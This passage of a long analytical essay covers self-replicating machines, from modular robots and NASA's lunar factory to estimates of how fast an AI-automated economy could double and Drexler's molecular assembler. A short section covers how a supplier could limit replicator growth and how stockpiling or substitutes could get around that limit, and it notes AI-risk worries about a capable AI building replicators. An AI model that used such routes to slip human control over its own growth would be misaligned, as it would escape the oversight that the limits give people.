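| Jacobson's railway, 1958 | A self-propelled engine with sensors and instructions | Chose two passing engines and parked them together | Built the engines and track, placed the seed |
| Chirikjian's LEGO robots, early 2000s | A programmable controller | Moved a few units into place | Built the units and prepared the site |
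| Zykov and colleagues' cubes, 2005 | A robotic cube | Assembled cubes into another robot | Made the cubes |
| Griffith's blocks, 2005 | A block with sensors, hooks and a program | Collected matching blocks and rejected wrong ones | Built and programmed the blocks, ran the table |
| MIT's lattice robot, 2024 | A motorised joint with a microcontroller | Stacked eight modules | Fed in each module, connected the power |
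| Columbia's Truss Links, 2024 | A motorised bar with a battery | Lifted six links so that they could form a tetrahedron | Steered the links, built the terrain |
| Xenobots, 2021 | A living frog cell | Pushed loose cells into clusters | Supplied the cells and the dish |
| RepRap | A motor or circuit board | Made plastic parts from filament | Bought the other parts, assembled the printer |

Some builders have made the objection themselves. Jacobson thought models like his should be rated more elegant the simpler their parts and surroundings were. Abdel-Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that earlier modular robots had reproduced, but say the complexity of a single module can make such systems impractical to scale up. Von Neumann knew that overly capable parts make the result trivial, but in 1949 he also warned against parts that are too small, because the designer then gets stuck on questions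 that come before replication.

Chirikjian's ratio of a machine's complexity to that of its inputs gives a rough score. If each module counts as one unit, Penrose's pair and Jacobson's train both score 2, the Columbia tetrahedron scores 6 and the MIT robot scores 8. These scores are well below the tens or hundreds that Chirikjian estimated for engineered replicators, so the result depends a good deal on how one measures complexity. The ratio also undervalues RepRap's manufacturing. The printer turns plain filament into brackets, but it scores low because it needs a motor from elsewhere.

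Defenders of these machines reply that needing complex inputs does not rule out replication, because many organisms need them too. A bacterium in broth takes in amino acids that it did not make, and many animals cannot live without vitamins from their food. Viruses are even more dependent, since they need the machinery of a living cell to copy themselves, but biologists still say that they replicate.

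This reply is right about the word, because it would be arbitrary to deny it to Penrose's blocks, which formed new pairs only when there was already a pair to copy. Other machines can also be checked for whether the parent caused the copying. Jacobson's engines circled indefinitely unless a pair was already on a siding, so the pair did cause it. At MIT the first robot did the lifting, but a central computer held the plan for the second. A person could have stacked the modules by hand with much the same result, so the parent served mainly as an assembly tool.

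The comparison with cells is weaker evidence that such robots are approaching independence. One module is an eighth of the MIT robot, whereas an amino acid is tiny and simple compared with a bacterium. Nobody has to manufacture amino acids, because plants make their own from air, water and minerals, and animals can get theirs by eating plants. Motors and circuit boards come only from factories that people run.

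A virus is therefore the closest biological match for these robots, with the electronics industry as the host. But a virus finds new hosts because cells multiply by themselves, whereas the electronics industry makes more modules only when someone orders them.

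## Factory designs and the parts they cannot make

A replicator that could not order motors and circuit boards would have to make them, which would also require a mine, a chemical plant and a power station. Engineers who have tried to design such a replicator have therefore ended up designing factories or whole industries. On paper, most of a copy's weight is fairly easy to account for. The designs differ mainly in how they deal with the remaining parts, which are light and complicated.

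### NASA's lunar factory

In NASA's summer study, the 100-tonne seed would land on the Moon and unpack over a year into a disc 120 metres across. Mining robots, modified from front loaders, would dig soil from a ring-shaped pit around it. The chemical plant would sort the soil into minerals with an electric field and extract the elements with hydrofluoric acid. Other machines would cast parts in iron, aluminium, magnesium or molten rock and finish the most precise ones with lasers. Robots would assemble the parts and carry them to the edge of the disc, where the factory would grow. A canopy of solar cells would supply the power.

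| Subsystem of the seed | Estimated mass in tonnes |
|---|---|
| Chemical processing | 15.3 to 76.4 |
| Solar canopy | 22 |
| Fabrication of parts | 0.1 to 20.4 |
| Paving robots, which melt soil into a floor | 12 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 |
| Mobile assembly and repair robots | 4 |
| Central computer | 2.2 |
| Fixed assembly robots | 0.1 to 1.2 |
| Warehouse, transport vehicles, navigation beacons | 3 |
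| Total | 63.1 to 145.6 |

The team called these estimates crude and the design a proof of principle. NASA lists a separate 3 tonnes for producing electronics. The lower total cannot include this, because only 137 kilograms of it is for fabrication of any kind. Freitas and Zachary (1981) described the same factory and explained how it would cast and finish its other parts, but left electronics to a separate paper by Zachary.

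The team chose 100 tonnes partly because four Apollo missions could have carried about that much. A much smaller seed would have been difficult, because some equipment doesn't work well below a certain size. The smallest practical acid plant weighs about a tonne, for example, and the design has two of 1.25 tonnes each.

The team also chose the copying time of one year as a trial value, rather than deriving it from the speed of the machines, and then estimated how much machinery could produce 100 tonnes of components in a working year. The growth table allows two calendar years for each working year, presumably because a solar-powered factory would stand idle during the two-week lunar night. If the first working year went to unpacking and the number of factories then doubled every working year, there would be 512 factories after ten working years, or twenty calendar years.

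NASA's most striking forecasts are for annual output of a million tonnes after ten working years and 4 billion tonnes after 18, or 20 and 36 calendar years after landing. They depend on all existing factories working together to build each new one, so that it can start helping sooner. The number of factories would then grow about 2.7-fold in each working year instead of doubling.

The team estimated that a complete description of the seed would take 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which now fits on a cheap memory card. Running the machines without people is a harder part of information closure. One of the best examples of automation that Freitas and Zachary could cite was a machining line at Ingersoll-Rand, where three operators and a supervisor did the work of about 30 operators. Another was a Japanese plant, then about to open, where 100 supervisory staff would oversee robots building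 robots.

The same gap comes up in a much smaller design. *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses the "Autofac", a machine shop shrunk to 50 kilograms and one cubic metre, with a robot in place of the machinist. A commenter objected that the design relies on an AI that can do a machinist's odd jobs, such as changing worn cutting edges and clearing tangled metal shavings, and that no such AI was in use.

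### What a closure percentage measures

The NASA report mentions closure of 90–96%, but that range comes from earlier studies of space manufacturing plants that were not meant to replicate. For its own factory, the team calculated only whether lunar soil contained enough of each chemical element. The calculation starts with the extraction ratio R, the kilograms of soil that the factory must process to get the amount of an element in one kilogram of factory:

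R = share of the element in the factory ÷ (share in the soil × fraction recovered)

Lunar soil in the dark plains, or maria, is 13.2% iron, and the team assumed that the chemical plant would recover 93% of each element. If the factory is 30% iron, R is 0.30 ÷ (0.132 × 0.93), or about 2.4. Copper is only 14.4 parts per million of the soil, so if the factory is 1% copper, R is about 747. A factory that processed 3 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product would get all the iron it needed but only 0.4% of the copper. If nothing else ran short, closure by mass would be 99%, but the factory would have almost no copper wire.

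In NASA's figures, the last few percent of closure require most of the digging. A factory built from 18 well-chosen elements would need 45 tonnes of soil per tonne of factory to reach 100% closure, or 4,500 tonnes per copy. One that used the 84 elements of American industry in their usual proportions would need 2,984 tonnes per tonne, or nearly 300,000 tonnes per copy. Both would pass 90% closure at somewhere between 2 and 14 tonnes per tonne. The team concluded that it might well be cheaper to import the last 5–10%.

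This measure counts a kilogram of purified silicon the same as a kilogram of finished chips, so it does not show whether a factory that has the elements it needs also has the parts. NASA's designers proposed checking whether the factory can make every kind of part it needs, in large enough numbers and quickly enough, but they did not calculate a percentage for parts.

Closure by kind of part could be much lower than closure by mass. Suppose a 100-tonne factory contains 1,000 kinds of part. It makes 400 of them, such as girders, floor slabs, pipes and cables, which together weigh 96 tonnes. It cannot make the other 600, which are chips, sensors, bearings, seals and lenses with a total weight of 4 tonnes. Closure is 96% by mass and 40% by kind of part.

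Adding machines to make the missing parts can create further gaps, since each new machine has parts of its own. Suppose each missing kind of part requires, on average, r more kinds that the factory also lacks. The designers then have to provide for 600 ÷ (1 − r) kinds in total, which is 1,200 if r is 0.5 and 6,000 if r is 0.9. If r stays at 1 or more, the list never ends. NASA's team argued that it must end, because a limited set of machines makes all the others. This shows that a self-sufficient set of machines exists, but the team wrote that its minimum size was unknown.

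### Chips, bearings, lubricants and reagents

NASA gives microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments as examples of parts to import. These are light, but making them takes a long chain of other equipment. Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, estimated in *Are self replicating machines feasible* that a chip foundry costs around $10 billion and uses about 30 physical and chemical processes, with a large stock of reagents. He ruled out including one in a self-replicating system.

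Bearings are hard to make because their hardened steel balls have to be almost perfectly round and almost exactly the same size. The machines that grind them have to run very smoothly, so they need good bearings of their own. People solved this problem by building slightly better machines over many generations, and a new factory would have to repeat some of that work or import the bearings.

Lubricants are much simpler than chips, but ordinary oil is largely carbon, which makes up only about 100 parts per million of lunar soil. Ellery would use silicone oil instead. His process turns methane and steam from the soil into methanol, then reacts the methanol with hydrochloric acid to make chloromethane. The chloromethane reacts with silicon to form a compound that water converts into silicone, releasing the acid for reuse.

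The acid is a reagent, a chemical that the process needs but does not end up in the product, so a list of the finished factory's materials may leave it out. But each new factory needs a working stock of acid, and any that leaks must be replaced. Chlorine is even scarcer in lunar soil than carbon, so Ellery planned to import it as ordinary salt.

### Ways to do without imports

In 1995, Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt proposed a desert version of the self-replicating factory. As *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes it, small robots called auxons would run along a grid of electrified ceramic track. Some would scrape up topsoil and carry it to electric ovens, and others would turn the resulting metals and silicon into machine parts and solar panels. In *Robot, Build Thyself*, Bass pictured them covering the old White Sands missile range in New Mexico, with solar panels for hundreds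 of miles in every direction.

Lackner and Wendt expected the robot population to double every three to six months. They planned to use only the ten most common elements that their process could extract, so the colony would waste little energy on soil it didn't need. The ovens would run at up to 2,300 °C, and they admitted that hydrogen was very likely to leak at that heat. Freitas and Merkle also point out that the plan never specifies what the robots, crucibles, temperature sensors or chip-making plant would be made of. This makes the doubling time hard to evaluate, since the calculation may leave out the parts that take longest to make.

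Elsewhere in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle compare the sizes of several replicators, listing the auxons at about 20 kilograms and NASA's factory at 100 tonnes. If 20 kilograms is the mass of one robot, the comparison is misleading, because an auxon can't copy itself without the ovens, the track and the other kinds of robot.

In *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization*, Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2013) gave up the idea of a seed that copies itself. In their plan, the first machines on the Moon would be too limited to replicate, and would build cruder ones from poor local materials. Lunar industry would then advance from the equivalent of eighteenth-century machinery over a few decades, with knowledge and some parts from Earth. Specialised sites would trade with each other rather than form a single compact factory,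 so one laboratory could make chips for the whole Moon.

Earth would send complete machines at first, then boxes of electronics, then only chips for circuit boards made on the Moon. Next, the lunar industry would build its own lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, and in the following generation it would make its own chips. Metzger and colleagues agree with NASA that nearly full closure is far easier than full closure. But they argue that an industry that keeps growing exponentially can't stop at nearly full closure, because within a few decades even the chips would cost too much to launch.

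In the basic scenario, rockets land 12 tonnes of equipment over about 20 years, which grows into an industry of 156 tonnes with 60 humanoid robots. If manufacturing is faster and rockets land 41 tonnes, the industry could reach as much as 40,000 tonnes, with 100,000 robots. The second scenario uses about three and a half times as much cargo but produces up to about 250 times as much industry, so the outcome depends heavily on the assumptions. The cost estimate leaves out developing the technology and operating the robots from Earth.

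The plan's most doubtful step is building lithography machines on the Moon. Metzger and colleagues expected that after another couple of decades of progress, robots would build them there as easily as human workers do on Earth. But only a handful of companies on Earth can build these machines, so the task would be very hard even if robots became as skilled as people.

Ellery tried to replace the most difficult parts. He concentrated on the electric motor, because lathes, drills, pumps and robot arms are largely motors in different arrangements. High-performance magnets need rare elements, so he chose a motor that uses coils instead. His first prototype, with printed plastic parts and wires that contract when heated, had too much friction. A metal version worked but turned only about once a second.

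Ellery then turned to a conventional motor, whose core consists of thin steel layers separated by plastic. By 2016 he had printed the steel layers, but the printer joined them with small struts that would let unwanted currents flow between them. Someone still had to wind the wire and assemble the motor. Ellery saw no fundamental obstacle to a fully printed motor but expected the work to take a long time.

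Ellery proposed replacing chips with vacuum tubes made mainly of nickel, tungsten and glass or ceramic. A tube can last a long time if left on, and one in a BBC transmitter ran for 232,592 hours, or about 26 years. The factory would print a small circuit of artificial neurons for each job instead of building a general-purpose computer. Ellery's group tested a two-neuron circuit that steered a small robot around obstacles on a desk, but had not yet printed one.

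Running a mine and a chemical plant is a much larger job, and giving up chips would make it harder. Von Neumann's estimate for a computer with 5,000 tubes showed that each tube could be allowed to fail only very rarely. Memory would also be a problem, because Ellery would store programs in magnetic cores, small rings that traditionally hold one bit each. If his factory needed as long a description as NASA's, storing it would take 272 billion rings, which would weigh 27 tonnes even at a tenth of a milligram each.

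### What happens when imports are limited

A 100-tonne factory with 96% closure by mass would need 4 tonnes of imported parts for each copy of itself. If each factory took a year to copy itself, ten years of doubling would produce 1,023 new factories and require 4,092 tonnes of imported parts.

Now suppose the supplier ships at most 40 tonnes a year and the factories cannot save unused parts. The limit makes no difference for four years, while the number of factories rises to 16. In the fifth year they could build 16 more but have parts for only ten, and from then on the total grows by ten a year. After ten years there are 76 factories, instead of the 1,024 that ten doublings would have produced. The total does not pass 1,024 until year 105.

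Higher closure only delays the switch to linear growth, unless it reaches 100%.

| Closure by mass | Imports per copy | Most copies per year | Factories after 10 years | Factories after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 4 tonnes | 10 | 76 | 176 |
| 99% | 1 tonne | 40 | 224 | 624 |
| 99.9% | 100 kg | 400 | 912 | 4,912 |
| 100% | None | No limit from imports | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |

At 99.9% closure, the cap has little effect in the first ten years, and an observer could easily mistake this factory for a fully independent one. After twenty years, it trails the fully closed factory by a factor of more than 200.

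These figures hold only if imported parts never wear out. If the parts last ten years on average, each factory with 96% closure needs 0.4 tonnes of replacements a year. A hundred factories would use up all 40 tonnes, so the number of factories could not stay above 100. With no imports, existing factories would keep running for a while and then start to fail.

### How long a supplier could limit growth

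A supplier can impose such a limit even if the factories do not respond to any other instruction. To do so, it must know how many parts it has shipped, be able to stop shipping them and be their only source.

Stockpiling weakens this control. If the factories in the example could save parts from the early years, there would be 101 factories after ten years instead of 76. The gain is modest because the yearly shipments are small, and a large shipment made in advance would matter much more. The lightest parts are the easiest to stockpile, and some of them are the hardest to make. If chips were the only import and each factory needed 10 kilograms of them, ten doublings would take about 10.2 tonnes, less than the 12 tonnes that Metzger and colleagues would land to start their whole industry. A limit on tonnage would be almost useless in that case, so the supplier would have to count chips.

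A factory could also get around the limit by using substitutes. Aluminium wire can replace copper in many uses, and vacuum tubes might replace chips in some. A substitute may be slower, heavier or less reliable and still be enough to keep the factory growing. The supplier of the original part might not learn that a substitute works until the factory stops ordering.

Ellery deliberately kept his design dependent on salt from Earth, a "salt contingency" that he claimed would rule out uncontrolled replication. That claim seems too strong, given the soil figures in the NASA report. Soil in the lunar maria contains 25.6 parts per million of chlorine, so the 4,500 tonnes that NASA's 18-element factory would dig for each copy contain about 115 kilograms of it. Extracting the chlorine would be slow and expensive, but a factory with suitable equipment could do it. The restriction would hardly slow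 a replicator on Earth, where salt is cheap and abundant in the sea.

The factory's owners may also want to end the imports, because they are expensive and a supplier can raise the price or refuse to sell. In Metzger and colleagues' plan, people on Earth would lose this form of control as soon as the lunar industry could make its own chips. But if a single laboratory made chips for the whole Moon, shutting it down would have much the same effect as stopping shipments from Earth, at least until the industry built a second one.

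## How fast an automated industry could copy itself

A factory on the Moon would have to make or import everything an industrial economy produces. An economy on Earth already has its chip plants, acid works and bearing grinders, but it can't manufacture workers. Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that the supply of workers has always been the critical limit on physical production. Extra factories are of little use without people to staff them, so the United States consumes about four-fifths of what it produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

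If machines could do all the work, the size of the human workforce would no longer limit growth, because the economy could manufacture its own workers. Most of its output could go into more mines, factories and robots, which would produce still more. The industries would together form a self-replicating system, whose maximum growth rate, with all output reinvested, would be the von Neumann growth rate.

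Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, estimates how fast an automated industry could copy itself in his 2026 series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion*. He assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost, and at first keeps all other technology as it is. Under this assumption, AI could do the work that still required people in Freitas and Merkle's example of the American factory system. Binder finds that such an economy could double its physical output about once a year.

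### The equation behind the estimate

Industries use up part of what they make in further production, as when a steel mill burns coal. Another part replaces equipment that has worn out. Binder sets consumption and foreign trade to zero, so everything left becomes new equipment and buildings. For yearly output x, this gives:

x = Ax + Dx + K(dx/dt)

Here A is how much the economy uses up to make one unit of output, and D is how much it needs each year for replacements. K is the capital (machines, buildings and other lasting equipment) that it needs to produce one unit a year, and dx/dt is the speed at which yearly output is rising. In steady growth at rate g, dx/dt equals gx, so:

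gKx = (I − A − D)x

The left-hand side is the new capital needed to grow at rate g, and the right-hand side is what remains after inputs and replacements. For a single industry, I is 1.

Suppose an economy makes only one product. Making each unit uses up 0.5 units as input and 0.1 units as replacements, which leaves 0.4 units to invest. If producing one more unit a year takes 0.5 units of capital, the growth rate g satisfies 0.5g = 0.4, so g is 0.8 a year. With continuous compounding, output doubles in ln 2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.87 years, or about ten months.

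With hundreds of industries, x becomes a list of outputs, and A, D and K become tables of what each industry needs from every other. The equation then determines the mix of industries as well as the speed of growth. Suppose that making one unit of machinery a year takes half a unit of metal and 0.6 units of machinery as capital, that making one unit of metal a year takes 0.8 units of machinery as capital, and that nothing wears out. Each unit of machinery output then requires 0.6 + (0.5 × 0.8) = 1 unit of capital, so the economy can grow at a rate of 1 a year. To sustain that rate, it must make exactly half as much metal as machinery. Extra foundries would stand idle, while a shortage of them would leave machine makers without enough metal.

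### Costs, working hours and the main result

Binder takes A, D and K from the US government's tables for 2017, which record what roughly 400 industries buy from one another and what equipment and buildings they own. He also includes the public infrastructure that private industry depends on, such as roads and water systems. He adds two industries to replace human labour, one that makes robots and one that sells computing.

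He assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and works almost around the clock, doing the work of about four full-time employees. At $30 an hour, that work is worth about $260,000 a year, so the robot pays for itself in six weeks. For computing, he uses the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that a million billion calculations a second are plausibly enough to match a human brain. On that estimate, a server with eight AI chips would replace more than 100 workers and would cost about $425,000, including its share of the data centre.

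At these prices, the cost of robots and computing barely slows the economy. If they cost ten times as much, the growth rate in Binder's middle case falls from 0.79 to 0.46 a year, and the doubling time rises from about ten months to a year and a half. This is hard to reconcile with a claim in his later article that a tenfold increase would not affect growth significantly. The increase may also be larger than tenfold, because Carlsmith's plausible range for the computing needed to match the brain spans a factor of 10,000.

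The hours that factories run also have a large effect. The table gives Binder's annual growth rates as he adds each complication to the ones above it.

| Complication added | Current hours | Emergency utilization | All 168 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (labour is free) | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Twice as much capital for mining and fossil fuels | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
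| Construction and delivery delays | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Consumption of part of the output | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Emergency utilization means every plant runs day and night, as in a wartime mobilisation, but still stops for maintenance, tool changes and cooling. In the last column, plants never stop. Binder expects a robot economy to fall somewhere between the two, so his main estimate is a growth rate of 0.59 to 0.95 a year, equivalent to a doubling time of between 1.2 years and nine months. These figures date from May 2026, when he made his assumptions about robots and computing more realistic, which moderately lowered the growth rates. Data for other rich countries give similar results.

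In the fastest-growing economy, machinery would make up 17.1% of output, up from 1.1% today, and construction 19.5%, up from 4.7%. Robots would account for only 1.4% and data centres for 0.5%, because most of the work would go into the factories, furnaces and power stations that make everything else.

### Delays, materials and consumption

A half-built factory produces nothing, so construction time slows growth. In the one-product example, the economy doubles every ten months if new capital can be used immediately. A delay of L years between making capital and using it changes the growth rate from 0.8 to g = 0.8e^(−gL). A half-year delay lowers g to about 0.59, and a two-year delay lowers it to about 0.38, which more than doubles the doubling time. The same delay reduces growth more in a faster economy, because that economy would otherwise have grown more during the delay.

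Binder assumes average delays of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. Materials arrive throughout construction, so a six-month average delay means a building takes a year. The best current projects are faster, as Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but many factories take up to two years. With average delays of two years for buildings and six months for equipment, the emergency rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.46 before any allowance for scarce materials.

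Mining poorer ore takes more equipment, and the average copper ore mined has declined from about 2% copper in 1900 to 0.5%. Binder estimates that copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines would need two to three times as much capital per tonne over the first several doublings. Even so, poorer ores of all kinds would take only about 0.02 off the yearly growth rate, because mining is a small part of the economy and iron, the metal an automated industry would need most, is plentiful.

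Oil is scarcer, and building the capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's reserves. Coal would last much longer, but burning so much of it would be catastrophic for the climate. An economy that avoided both fuels would have to run on electricity, and its power stations would take more capital to build. Using projected costs for 2030, Binder calculates a growth rate of 0.50 for an economy run on nuclear power and 0.45 for one run on solar panels with four hours of battery storage, compared with 0.79 for fossil fuels.

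These figures make his main estimate look optimistic. He intends the third row of the table to cover the switch to renewable power as well as poorer ores, but it lowers the emergency rate only to 0.70. An all-electric economy would start from a rate of 0.45 or 0.50, and construction delays would slow growth further. Four hours of batteries would also be too little to run factories through the night. In the later article, Binder puts the doubling time of an electric economy closer to two years than one.

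People would also want to consume some of the output. A standard economic formula for balancing present consumption against future growth lowers the two main rates to 0.32 and 0.57 a year, with doubling times of about 2.2 and 1.2 years. Binder thinks competition might push reinvestment higher. If two countries start equal and could each grow at 0.8 a year, one that reinvests everything would produce about twice as much after two years as one that reinvests half.

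### Starting from the present economy

No country has the mix of industries needed to grow this fast. The United States produces plenty of consumer goods and services but too little machinery and metal, and it has few robots. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how long it would take to shift to the right mix.

Binder begins with a simple version in which investors put a fixed share of national output into a fully automated sector, which also reinvests everything it makes. If they invest 13%, roughly what the United States now spends on buildings and equipment, total output doubles in about five years. If they invest only 0.1%, it takes about twelve. The difference is small because a sector that doubles about once a year needs only one extra year to make up for receiving half as much investment. Going from 13% to 0.1% means halving the investment about seven times,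 which adds about seven years.

A more detailed version tracks 71 industries and holds consumption at its current level. Machinery and metal production double within months because they start small. Power generation is slowest because it is already large and takes a lot of capital to expand, so Binder uses energy output to represent the whole economy. At emergency utilization with no construction delays, energy output doubles in 2.4 years. With half-year delays and half of all output going to investment, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second only 2.3, because by then the mix of industries is close to ideal. The number of robots rises from almost none to about 20 million around the fourth year.

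Scrapping existing buildings and machines for parts would save a few months at most, because people still need most of them and parts from a house are of little use in building a steelworks.

Real economies would probably be slower at first than the modelled one. In the model, a planner who knows every industry's needs directs investment, and automation is complete from the first day. Binder expects investors to take time to react and the first automated construction projects to run late. But much of the shift towards automation and heavy industry could happen before AGI arrives, which would shorten the delay afterwards.

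In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder lets production methods change. An economy without human workers would not need their offices. It could build cheaper machines that wear out sooner, because a machine that lasts 30 years is a poor investment in an economy that doubles every year. It could also go back to older methods. In 1947, American industry used more workers and fewer machines per unit of output, and by his calculation it could have grown more than twice as fast as in 2017 if labour had been free. Together, these changes give a growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

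This estimate is less secure than the first. For example, the savings from shorter-lived equipment rest partly on guesses that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, made without measurements. Binder is most confident in the savings from removing offices and other things that only human workers need. With shortened construction delays, these savings alone bring the growth rate to 0.88, a doubling time of about nine months.

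### Davidson and Hadshar's estimate

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, estimates a similar speed using rougher methods. It divides the process into three stages. In the first, AI systems direct human workers, who might wear cameras and microphones so that the AI can follow their work and advise them. In the second, robots replace the workers and build more robots. In the third, nanotechnology, very small machines do the building.

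Davidson and Hadshar expect the first stage to raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply a factor of two for more productive workers, three for better-run firms and two for office workers who move into manual jobs. They base the first two factors on the present gap between average and top performers, so the estimate assumes that AI advice can largely close that gap. Binder is more cautious about factories. He treats only about a third of the spread in their productivity as removable by AI, and attributes the rest to location, pricing and measurement error.

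For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots would initially double in about a year, compared with six years for the most recent doubling. One of their two methods compares what factories produce with what they are worth. In 2022, American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the note prints billions, apparently by mistake). At that rate, they would need about two years to produce the value of their own equipment. Davidson and Hadshar then suppose that superhuman management could make the equipment two to four times as productive, which brings the figure to a year or less. This result depends heavily on the guess about management, and the calculation covers only manufacturing, although a growing industry would also need more mines and power stations.

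The second method is to estimate how quickly a humanoid robot could pay for itself. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. Davidson and Hadshar assume that a robot would do three times as much work by running day and night, and that expert AI direction would double its output again, making its work worth $240,000 a year. If the robot cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But that price assumes that robot makers can use existing factories. Building enough new ones would cost more, especially if done quickly, so they raise the estimate to between one and two years. They then halve it, assuming that human designers and managers account for half of a robot's cost.

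Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note, and their estimates of the doubling time vary a little. They put it on the order of a year in the main text but end the appendix with "a few years, rather than months or decades".

They also expect growth to speed up as robot makers gain experience. In many industries, costs halve after production has doubled a few times. If robots became half as expensive after every three doublings, and the first three doublings took a year each, the next three would take six months each and the three after that would take three months each. Continued indefinitely, this pattern would fit infinitely many doublings into six years, so some physical limit would have to stop it. They suggest that the fastest possible doubling time is days or weeks.

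Davidson and Hadshar's estimate shares an approach with Binder's, so the agreement between them is weaker support than it appears. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt with suggesting the comparison between output and capital, and Arnscheidt also did early work on Binder's project.

Both estimates also assume full automation rather than forecasting it. Binder writes that current AI systems are not close to AGI and that his attempts to automate his job have failed. Vasco Grilo reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), and commented that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is.

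### Whether chip production could keep up

Even with full automation, the supply of advanced chips might limit how fast the rest of industry could grow. Robots and data centres need these chips, and new chip plants take a long time to build and bring into use. If the rest of industry doubled every year but chip production doubled only every three years, after six years the rest of industry would be 64 times as large and chip production only four times as large. Each robot or factory would have to need far fewer chips, or growth would slow to the pace of chip production.

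Binder doubts that this would happen in a mature automated economy. In his model, all electronics manufacturing accounts for only 6.4% of output, so the economy could build many more chip plants and start them early enough to allow for the long lead times. It might also use older kinds of chips, which are easier to mass-produce. When he gave each industry its own delays, including 90 days to process an advanced silicon wafer and extra time to get a new plant working, the overall growth rate hardly changed.

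However, an industry that makes up a small share of output can't necessarily expand quickly. By the same reasoning, chips would have looked unimportant to the lunar factory because they weighed almost nothing. The input-output tables record what chip makers buy, and in the model, ten times as much of everything yields ten times as many chips. How realistic this is depends on how much of the difficulty lies in experience that money can't quickly buy. Binder's assumption of AGI partly addresses this, since AI workers would be as capable as human engineers, but even capable engineers need time to get a new process working.

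The data are also too coarse to settle the question. The capital figures are broken down into only about 70 broad industries, so the model gives a chip plant as much capital per dollar of output as the average maker of computers and electronics. Binder has acknowledged that a broad category could hide a bottleneck, and that he has not looked into this in detail.

In Binder's fourth post, *The AI Industrial Explosion* asks how fast an energy system could reproduce itself with better technology. He designs a lightweight solar grid that lasts only a year, using a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale. With batteries and 1,000 kilometres of transmission lines, it could double in as little as 16 days. He also concedes that vehicles, robots and silicon chips might limit growth more tightly than energy, because they need longer supply chains and more advanced manufacturing. A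 chip shortage is therefore a strong objection to doublings every few weeks, though it is less clear whether it would prevent doublings every year or two.

### Unautomated tasks, demand and regulation

The economists Jones and Tonetti find that automation raises the growth rate remarkably slowly. In their model, machines improve quickly and people improve slowly, so the tasks that people still do are "weak links" that limit output even after machines have taken over most tasks. Making every other task cheaper cannot fully compensate for them.

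Binder replies that automation would free people to do whatever machines could not. Suppose production consists of 20 tasks that need equal amounts of labour, and machines can do 19 of them. If everyone moves to the remaining task, output can grow twentyfold before the economy runs out of workers. That is a little over four doublings, and he expects AI to have learned the last task by then.

The reply works best for jobs that most people can learn quickly. If the remaining task were adjusting lithography machines, a former delivery driver could not take it over next week, and the limit would be the number of people with the right skill. Binder makes a stronger point when he says that some jobs don't matter for this purpose, since an economy can double its output of steel and robots without automating doctors, lawyers or babysitters.

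Others doubt that anyone would want so much, since people will not buy twice as many cars every year. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. A tenfold increase is only 3.3 doublings, so consumer demand might keep the expansion going for several years but not for decades. Further growth would have to come from new kinds of goods, or from governments and companies that build to outdo their rivals, as in an arms race, where there is no natural point at which everybody has enough.

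The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* argues that much higher growth rates are implausible because advanced economies have struggled to sustain even 3% a year. But those economies all depended on human workers, whom they could not manufacture. Their history is good evidence about partly automated economies but weaker evidence about the robot economy Binder describes. The two sides also measure growth differently. Binder counts physical output and does not convert it into GDP, because he thinks prices would change so much in a robot economy that the conversion would be misleading.

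Governments could also forbid or restrict automated industry. The 2017 tables describe factories that complied with American regulations, so the first estimate includes the cost of those rules. The faster estimate of four to eight months assumes that all regulatory delays disappear. Neither estimate accounts for a ban or a cap on the number of robots. Binder accepts that regulation would slow deployment but doubts that it could prevent deployment everywhere. If one American state banned the robots, companies would build in the next, and if the United States and China agreed to stop, they would still have to stop every other country. A country that allowed automated industry would soon be far richer and better armed than its neighbours.

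Binder's argument requires only one country with enough land, energy and raw materials to agree. But that country would also need advanced chips, and would depend on the few countries that can make them until it could make its own.

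## Molecular and biological replicators

Some bacteria can copy themselves in 15 to 20 minutes using chemicals from their surroundings. An automated economy would need hundreds of industries, including chip plants, to copy itself, and would take months even on optimistic assumptions. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that people could one day build machines smaller than a living cell that would copy themselves about as fast as bacteria. Such machines might not need most of the industrial economy.

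Nobody has built a self-replicating molecular machine. Writers on AI risk still discuss the idea because they suspect that a very capable AI system might find a way to build one.

### Drexler's assembler

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes Drexler's description of a molecular assembler as a box with an arm about a hundred atoms long. A device behind the box reads a tape whose pattern controls how the arm moves and which tool it uses. Conveyors deliver small groups of atoms. The arm presses each group against an unfinished object, and a chemical reaction bonds it there.

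To copy itself, the assembler would also need a source of energy and machinery to process raw chemicals. Drexler writes that the tape would include instructions for making the tape itself, presumably by running a copier, as in von Neumann's design.

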